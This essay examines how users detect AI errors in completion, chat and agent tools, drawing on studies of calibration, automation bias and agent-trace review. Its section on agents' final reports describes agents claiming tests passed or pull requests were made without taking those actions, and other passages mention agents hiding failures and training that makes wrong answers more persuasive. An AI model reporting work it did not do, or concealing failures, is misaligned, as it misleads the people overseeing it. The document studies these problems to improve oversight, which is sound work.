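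Users may be least likely to notice the errors they consider most severe. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of agent failure. Users generally expected the kinds they considered more severe to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and people may consider a failure severe partly because it is hidden. Users also reported experiencing the more noticeable kinds more often, perhaps partly because people can't report failures they missed. If so, user complaints are a poor guide to how common the less noticeable errors are.

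### The wrong column

Suppose the model matches customers by name when the shop owner wanted it to match by e-mail address. Two unrelated customers are called Peter Novak, so the rule deletes one. Anna Kovacs and "A. Kovacs" both stay on the list, although they are the same person. João and Maria Silva, the couple who share an address, also stay because their names differ.

With completion, the error is a single word in a line of code, "name" where "email" should be. The line appears right under the owner's comment describing what she wanted. With chat, the same word is somewhere in a complete program, perhaps below an explanation that the program compares customer names. She can find the error in either place before she runs anything.

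The agent deletes the rows, then counts the names that still occur more than once. It finds none and reports that the list is clean. Its check can't reveal the error because it uses the same wrong rule as the deletion. The owner may miss the error too. If she was worried about married couples and looks up the Silvas, she will find both and feel reassured, whereas looking up Anna Kovacs would have shown her the problem.

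The following numbers are invented, but they show how the four conditions combine.

| | Shown | Looks | Recognises | In time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Chat | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Taken together, the agent's figures mean that 39 of every 40 errors get through, although no single figure is disastrous. The figures would change if the agent were deployed differently. If it had to show a readable list of the rows before deleting them, the first and last figures could both approach 1.

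### Fewer errors, less visible

Low visibility doesn't necessarily leave the user with more errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes an error in 20 of 100 chat tasks. If the user notices 20% of the errors, she catches four and 16 remain. An agent that tests its work and repairs what it finds might leave only five errors in 100 tasks. If she notices 2.5% of those, one eighth of the rate in chat, about 4.9 remain, which is less than a third as many.

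This comparison depends on how many errors the tests leave. If they left 17 instead of five, she would miss about 16.6, slightly more than with chat. Tests also catch a script that crashes much more easily than one that runs without crashing but deletes the wrong Peter Novak, so successful testing can make the remaining errors harder to notice on average.

The agent's 4.9 unnoticed errors have already changed the database, while the 16 from chat are still in programs that the owner hasn't run. If an unnoticed agent error harms her more than about 3.3 times as much as an unnoticed chat error, the agent does more harm overall despite making fewer mistakes.

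### Errors over many steps

An agent's task usually takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. If the chance of an error is ε at every step, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a per-step error rate ε of 1%, a run of 50 steps has a 39.5% chance of containing an error, and the chance passes 50% at 69 steps. If ε falls to 0.1%, the chance doesn't pass 50% until 693 steps, so small improvements in accuracy allow much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that progress on short tests can look slower than it is.

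If errors are independent, the chance of making at least one is 39.5%. If they are also never repaired, the chance that at least one remains at the end is the same. Neither assumption holds well in practice.

Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a word at every turn, and asked for the running total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. The researchers then put wrong totals into the earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

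Errors that lead to more errors make a bad run worse, but they don't change the chance of a first error. Errors can also fail to be independent if they are concentrated in difficult tasks. Suppose that half of all runs have a 2% error rate per step and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but only 31.8% of 50-step runs would contain an error.

Agents also repair some of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repairs with a simple model that uses made-up probabilities. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

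Real agents recover less dependably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found mixed evidence on whether models can correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one comparison it describes, the weakest of three models corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct. A failed test or an error message gives an agent a clear reason to try again, so the mistakes it leaves uncorrected are likely to be ones that trigger neither.

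Later steps can then hide the original mistake. In the runs that Wang and colleagues took from the larger of their two collections, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and its symptom appeared much later. By then, the user may be looking at a tidy result based on a wrong assumption.

### Watching a reliable system

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why asking a person to watch for rare errors often fails as a safeguard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by in case something went wrong. She observed that a company installs such a system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

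The operator's attention is the first problem. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

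Operators may also fail to recognise a fault because their knowledge of how the process should behave fades when they no longer control it themselves. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, operators can't check its individual decisions and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

Automation can also use up the time people have to act. A control system that keeps compensating for a fault can "camouflage" it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously." An agent might instead hide a failure, for example by using last month's copy of a customer table without telling the user that it couldn't reach the current one.

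The comparison with plant operators is limited because they had to watch a process continuously and sometimes take over within seconds, whereas the shop owner can review a list of proposed deletions when she has time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies more to someone following a long trace. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

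Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even in a short search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which people became four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that it is hard to reduce. As an agent improves, its users may therefore become worse at finding the errors that remain. The total number of missed errors can still fall. In the baggage experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so people would miss about one-twelfth as many targets per thousand bags.

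### Automation bias and overreliance

A person may also stop looking for information because the software seems to have done it for her. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to use automated cues in place of one's own careful search. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes two kinds of human error: omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the software didn't point it out, and commission errors, in which she follows the software's wrong advice. The shop owner makes an omission error if she assumes all is well because the agent didn't mention the Novaks, and a commission error if she accepts a suggested line that uses the wrong column.

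*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with or without software that warned them of mistakes. Correct warnings reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those without the software.

The software both prevents and causes errors because prescribers follow its suggestions. If the cases were otherwise alike, it would reduce errors overall as long as it was right more than about 60% of the time, so these results don't mean that the prescribers would have been better off without it.

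Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The idea goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), disuse and abuse. One measure of overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's incorrect diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat. The share of all outputs that people accept doesn't measure overreliance, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is always right never relies on it too much. Someone who rejects everything also avoids overreliance, but gets no benefit from the system.

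*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that when a language model's recommendation is fluent and coherent, people are less likely to work out an alternative, and so more likely to accept it uncritically.

Overreliance isn't always caused by carelessness. In the invented figures for the customer list, the agent shows a sign of its error only half the time. If the owner read everything it showed her, visibility would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%. She still wouldn't catch the other errors, because the agent showed no sign of them, she didn't recognise them, or the rows were already gone.

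## Judging whether a single answer is right

A mistake in a completion or chat reply is usually on the shop owner's screen before she uses the text, but it can be hard to recognise. If she knows the subject, she can compare the text with what she knows. Otherwise she has to look for other signs of whether the model is right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe three signs of a model's confidence: the probability it computes for each token, the confidence it states when asked, and wording that can express doubt, such as a hedge or a refusal to answer. Some completion tools displayed the token probabilities. Chat users normally see only the text, so they depend on the model's stated confidence and its wording.

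### Probable text and correct text

A program can combine the token probabilities into a score for a whole output. If x is the prompt and y is an output of T tokens, the model's probability for the output is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

An answer's probability shrinks as the text gets longer. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.00003. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which brings the score in this example back to 0.9.

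A low probability doesn't necessarily indicate an error. When the owner's script needs a name for the cleaned list, the model may spread its probability over "clean_list", "unique_customers" and dozens of other names, all of which would work. In the line that compares customers, it might give "name" a probability of 95% because many similar scripts match people by name, although she wants to match them by e-mail address. A display that highlights improbable tokens would then draw her attention to the harmless variable name instead of the wrong column.

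*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a display helps. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected flawed solutions from OpenAI's Codex model to three short Python tasks. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and the display used for each, and allowed ten minutes per task.

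To predict the edits, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each task. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. They then set the cut-off for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
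| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average share of tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

Highlighting improbable tokens didn't help programmers on any of the researchers' measures. The highlights often fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", and one participant dismissed the highlights as noise. Programmers who didn't see the highlights still changed these tokens 23.2% of the time, almost as often as those who did, so the highlights had little influence on their edits.

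Highlighting predicted edits worked better on average, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Programmers with these highlights were significantly faster than those with highlights on improbable tokens, but the difference in speed from programmers with no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% of those who saw predicted edits highlighted.

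The prediction method also used other people's corrections of the same code, which no ordinary product would have. The experiment therefore shows that a good predictor of errors could be useful, but not that anyone can build one for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on records of how programmers edit suggestions.

Even good highlights can lead users to stop looking for errors too soon. In one task, deleting a highlighted "0" made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in a rare case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight left the bug in. Similar numbers did so in the other conditions, but those with the highlight submitted their faulty code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights. With so few people, this is only weak evidence of overreliance.

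A user's confidence can also be misleading. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, and were also more confident in their code. Insecure code often runs normally, so running it would not have corrected their impression.

### Measuring calibration

Confidence is useful to a reader only if it corresponds to how often the model is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

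ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / N) × |accᵦ − confᵦ|.

Here N is the total number of answers, nᵦ is the number in bin b, accᵦ is the share of those that are correct, and confᵦ is their average confidence. An ECE of zero means confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

For example, suppose that a model decides whether 100 pairs of customer records belong to the same person. It is 90% confident about 60 pairs and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

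ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of the difference. In this example, the model is overconfident about the first group and slightly underconfident about the second.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence will help find mistakes. The model in the example is right about 71 of the 100 pairs. If it were 71% confident about every pair, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show the owner which pairs to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

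### Separating the tuning from the template

When OpenAI and others moved from base models to chat, they trained the model further and placed its text inside a chat template. Either change could affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by testing six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

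The researchers tested each model in three forms: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with a plain text prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and calculated the calibration error from the model's probabilities for all four answer letters, A to D, on each question. The table gives averages over the six models.

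| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model without chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning accounts for about five sixths of the increase in calibration error, and the template for the rest. Both also made the models slightly more accurate, even though the models' probabilities became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The increase in error varied widely between models. From base model to chat, it rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smaller Gemma model.

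This is one of the few cases where researchers have measured the effects of the model and the chat format separately. A completion tool built on a tuned model would have most of the same calibration problem.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. If the next word in some context is "yes" 70% of the time, a base model predicts best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. When reinforcement learning rewards the answer that people prefer, the model does best by giving that answer every time. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes this as probability shifting towards the preferred answers instead of matching how often each possible answer occurs.

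An earlier experiment suggests that a different stage of training harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in two steps and measured its calibration after each. Training it to reproduce example answers made calibration worse, especially when another language model had written the examples. The reinforcement learning that followed did little further damage.

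Their result doesn't rule out harm from training on human preferences, because GPT-4 ranked the answers they used, and people might have chosen differently. The model's calibration had also worsened before reinforcement learning began. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned models as released by their developers, so their experiment can't show which stage of tuning does more harm.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

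Someone who can't see the token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of asking. They asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The base models had the lowest calibration error in all 18 combinations of model and method. The template's effect was less consistent. With the first method, for example, it raised the error in three of the tuned models and lowered it in the other three.

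They then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with the first method, 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases.

This increase had little to do with whether the answer was right. The researchers gave the model each question's four options one at a time and measured its confidence in each. Since only one option can be correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the options were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. The difference also appeared with mathematics problems, with questions that had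 no list of options, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where it ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having written an answer as evidence for it. The model can't be drawing on how it reached the answer, since many of the answers in its turn were options it wouldn't have chosen. Slight differences in wording between the two prompts may also explain some of the effect. For example, when asking for a percentage, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other.

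For the shop owner, this makes "Are you sure?" a poor way to check a chat reply. The reply is already in the assistant's turn, which tends to raise the model's confidence in it, while her question may make the model back down sycophantically. Pasting the program into a new chat as part of her own message and asking how likely it is to be correct may work better. In the experiments, presenting answers this way reduced calibration error without further training.

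### When stated confidence beats probability

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model factual questions and had them state their confidence in their answers. The confidence that these tuned models stated was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. On a set of trivia questions, asking for a percentage instead of using probabilities lowered the calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4.

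Asking for several guesses with a probability for each also helped. On science exam questions, GPT-4's error was 0.201 when it gave one guess and 0.056 when it gave four. However, stated confidence wasn't always better calibrated than a model's probabilities, and for Claude 1 it was worse on the same questions.

The later experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it measured something different. Tian and colleagues scored the model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored its confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones. In the later experiment, tuned models using the chat template had an average calibration error of 0.61 when they stated percentages, compared with 0.22 for the token probabilities.

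How overconfident a model appears can depend on which answers researchers score. Suppose a model picks the right option on 85% of four-option questions and states 90% confidence in any answer it is asked about. If researchers score only the answers it picks, its confidence is 5 percentage points too high. If they score all four options, only 25% are correct, so its confidence is 65 points too high.

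Tian and colleagues' measure is closer to the situation of a user who asks a question and wants to know how far to trust the reply. The other measure is more relevant when she brings an answer from elsewhere and wants the model to judge it. The models and questions also differed. Token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models Tian and colleagues tested, so the team estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often each answer appeared.

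Users can't easily look up how well a current model does on either measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer the nine as an illustration, not a complete survey. OpenAI had included such results in its report on GPT-4.

### What readers infer from an explanation

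A reader who can't see a model's probabilities can't use them to judge an answer, even if they are well calibrated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers get from the text. In the study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct, seeing the model's explanation but not its probabilities.

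Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a better guide, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates, but the explanations conveyed little of this information about which answers were doubtful. Readers were also much too confident on the multiple-choice questions.

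In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Explanations worded as sure or unsure did help readers when the wording matched the model's probabilities. The researchers reanalysed the readers' judgements using only the cases where an unsure explanation accompanied a low probability or a sure explanation accompanied a high one. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

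They still didn't answer more questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning tells a reader that she should check an answer, but she needs time, knowledge or another source to replace it. (The researchers had told participants not to look up the short-answer questions.)

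Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so far more of them were difficult than in ordinary use. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. The amount of overconfidence could therefore be quite different in everyday chats or with newer models. The poor AUC is a more general concern, because it measures whether readers can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, not how many are right.

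Training may make it harder to judge whether an answer is right. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often scored confident responses higher whether or not they were correct, which trained the language model to be overconfident. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval could also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. If judges can't see that an answer is wrong, they may reward it for being well argued, and the model then learns to argue well for wrong answers.

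### Hedges and confidence labels

People respond strongly to some expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the paper's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. The difference between doubt and certainty is much too large to be chance, but the order of similar phrases may not be reliable.

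An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues also found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", affected trust and reliance. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that these effects depended heavily on the exact wording.

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and it hedges on 12 of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones. A user who checks only the 20 hedged answers finds 12 of the 20 errors. If the same number of hedges fell at random, she would find about four. If the model hedged on every answer, she would have to check all 100 or choose for herself which to check.

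Warren and colleagues tested labels placed outside the reply in an experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds and then rated it. The question was about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or seriously wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

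Some participants saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage, or icons for sources, while others saw no indicator. On a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, the average was 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The indicated confidence therefore influenced perceived accuracy about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small.

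The researchers assigned high- and low-confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. This let them measure how people react to a label, but it doesn't show how a product with accurate labels would perform over time. A user who had seen low-confidence answers fail repeatedly might learn to take the label more seriously. Based on the results for a single encounter, even a perfectly accurate label would leave only a modest difference. If the two effects added up, right answers labelled high confidence would score about 0.3 points more than wrong answers labelled low confidence.

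Users also interpreted the confidence label in different ways. Of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it showed how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A user who reads "85% confident" this way might check less than she would without a label.

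When participants in the main experiment learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell sharply, and it fell further overall among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator. But ordinary users rarely have a researcher to tell them the right answer, so they may never learn of the error.

### Sources and web search

References let readers check an answer without relying on the model's confidence. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, searching online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources were among the most common ways to check an answer. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common. About 95% of respondents said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people check.

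A link helps only if the page exists and supports the claim, and the reader opens it. Warren and colleagues summarise another experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Participants who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. In other studies from the review, people often ignored ordinary links and were more likely to engage with evidence inside the interface, such as text that opens below a claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred excerpts that show which passage supports each statement.

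With traditional web search, the user has to do more of the checking herself by opening several pages and comparing them, but she can also see a disagreement that a single chat reply leaves out.

A traditional search engine also typically reports no match when a query has no relevant results. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which doesn't exist. In early 2024, Perplexity AI and Arc Search, two products that write answers from web searches, both described the theory confidently and gave fake citations for it.

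The example shows how a reply can hide a lack of evidence, but one query can't show how often this happened, and the products may have changed in the more than two years since. The example also doesn't show that people who use ordinary search reach better conclusions. Search results can contain mistakes too, and a reader who opens only the first result may miss others further down that disagree with it.

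Many chat assistants now search the web before they reply, so users don't have to choose between chat and web search. To check a factual claim, the shop owner could ask for the relevant passage and open the page it came from. But she can't look up whether her program should keep separate records for spouses, so she has to compare the rule in the code with what she wants.

### Whether chat hides errors

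It would be fair to criticize chat in particular for hiding errors if its wrong answers looked like its right ones, completion gave users better warning, and chat offered no adequate replacement for that warning.

Experiments by Steyvers and Warren and their colleagues show that readers often struggle to tell a chat model's wrong answers from its right ones. They mostly tested readers who had little besides the text to judge by. A pharmacist would be much more likely to notice the fivefold dose. The problem also occurs outside chat, since a code completion can contain the same plausible mistake with no explanation.

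The case for completion is weaker. A base model's probabilities are generally better calibrated, but many users never saw them, and users in the highlighting experiment didn't benefit from them. Completion's main advantage is that a short suggestion often appears in work the user already understands, so she can judge it without any measure of confidence. She loses most of this advantage when exploring unfamiliar code in the same interface, as Copilot's users found.

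The explanations that come with chat answers can reveal a wrong assumption, but they can also lengthen the reply and make the shop owner more confident without giving her anything she can check.

Chat has an advantage over completion in that the user can ask the model for sources, doubts and reasons, but each has a limit. Sources help only users who open them, and expressions of doubt help only if they tend to appear where the model is wrong. Questions about a previous reply are less useful because the model is overconfident in its own text. Users who accept the first reply get little benefit from any of these.

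The most useful questions ask for something the user can test. The shop owner could ask the chat model to invent a short customer list with a married couple who share an address, two unrelated people called Peter Novak, and one person under two spellings of her name. She could write down which records should remain, then run the program on the list. If a spouse or one of the Novaks disappears, she has found the error without judging how confident the model sounds.

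## Checking what an agent did

The shop owner can test a program written by a chat model on a made-up list before she runs it on her real one. By the time an agent reports that it has removed the duplicates, it has usually already changed the real list, and she has to check the records of the run to find out what happened.

### What each record can reveal

Agent products show some or all of six records. (A trace usually combines the tool calls with screenshots and the model's explanations.)

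| Record | Produced by | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Model | A wrong rule, if the plan states it | A later departure from the plan |
| Tool calls | Software | A command that compares names instead of e-mail addresses | A second customer table that the agent never opened |
| Screenshots | Software | A search filter set to the wrong city | Anything outside the picture or between two pictures |
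| Changed files or rows | Software | A deleted spouse or a renamed column | A change that the agent should have made but didn't |
| Test results | Software | A script that crashes | A mistake that no test covers |
| Final report | Model | A step that the agent admits it skipped | A false claim or an unstated assumption |

The model writes the plan and the report, so either can describe things that never happened. The software around the model records the tool calls, changes and test output as they occur, so these records are better evidence, although each covers only part of the work.

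If the agent never opened a relevant source, every step in its trace may still look sensible, and the user can notice the gap only if she knows that the source exists. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software, and often traced failures to incomplete investigation or premature action. Some agents went ahead even when the researchers had withheld the information needed to make the decision.

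An unstated assumption is nearly as hard to spot. A user who reads a command that keeps the oldest entry for each customer can see the rule, but not the assumption that the oldest postal address is still correct.

Links to sources can also lose context that a user needs. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the agent's link may see the page unsorted and unfiltered, and has to redo the search before she can check the answer.

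### What the final report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their tool calls in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

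Any readable report has to leave out most of the log. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and few users would want a sentence about every file search. A more serious problem is that some reports claimed results when the agent had not taken the action needed to produce them. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another included the claim that the agent had created a pull request (a proposed change for other people to review), but according to the log it had only read existing material.

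Having a second model check the report against the log doesn't reliably catch unsupported claims. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them, but the model had accepted 37 of those 63. They drew the sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so 63 in 99 isn't the rate for reports in general.

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans. The further a session departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in the agent's report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from the measure of resemblance. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log. The result is still a reason to compare the report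 with the log when an agent has departed from its plan.

A departure from the plan doesn't by itself suggest bad work, since developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. The reports were almost as incomplete in sessions that needed no correction as in those that did, so the shop owner can't judge the work by how thorough the report seems.

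### How well people find errors in a trace

Reading the trace gives the user more information, but people miss errors there too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

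In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they made errors in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

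In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants in the whole study noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

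The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. The specification took longest, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

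Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, search for the right thing and then copy the wrong number, and a flowchart of those steps will look fine.

The third study added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

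The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary):

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s.

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ is the average with the old one, and s is the standard deviation. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate this kind of measure. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

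| | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

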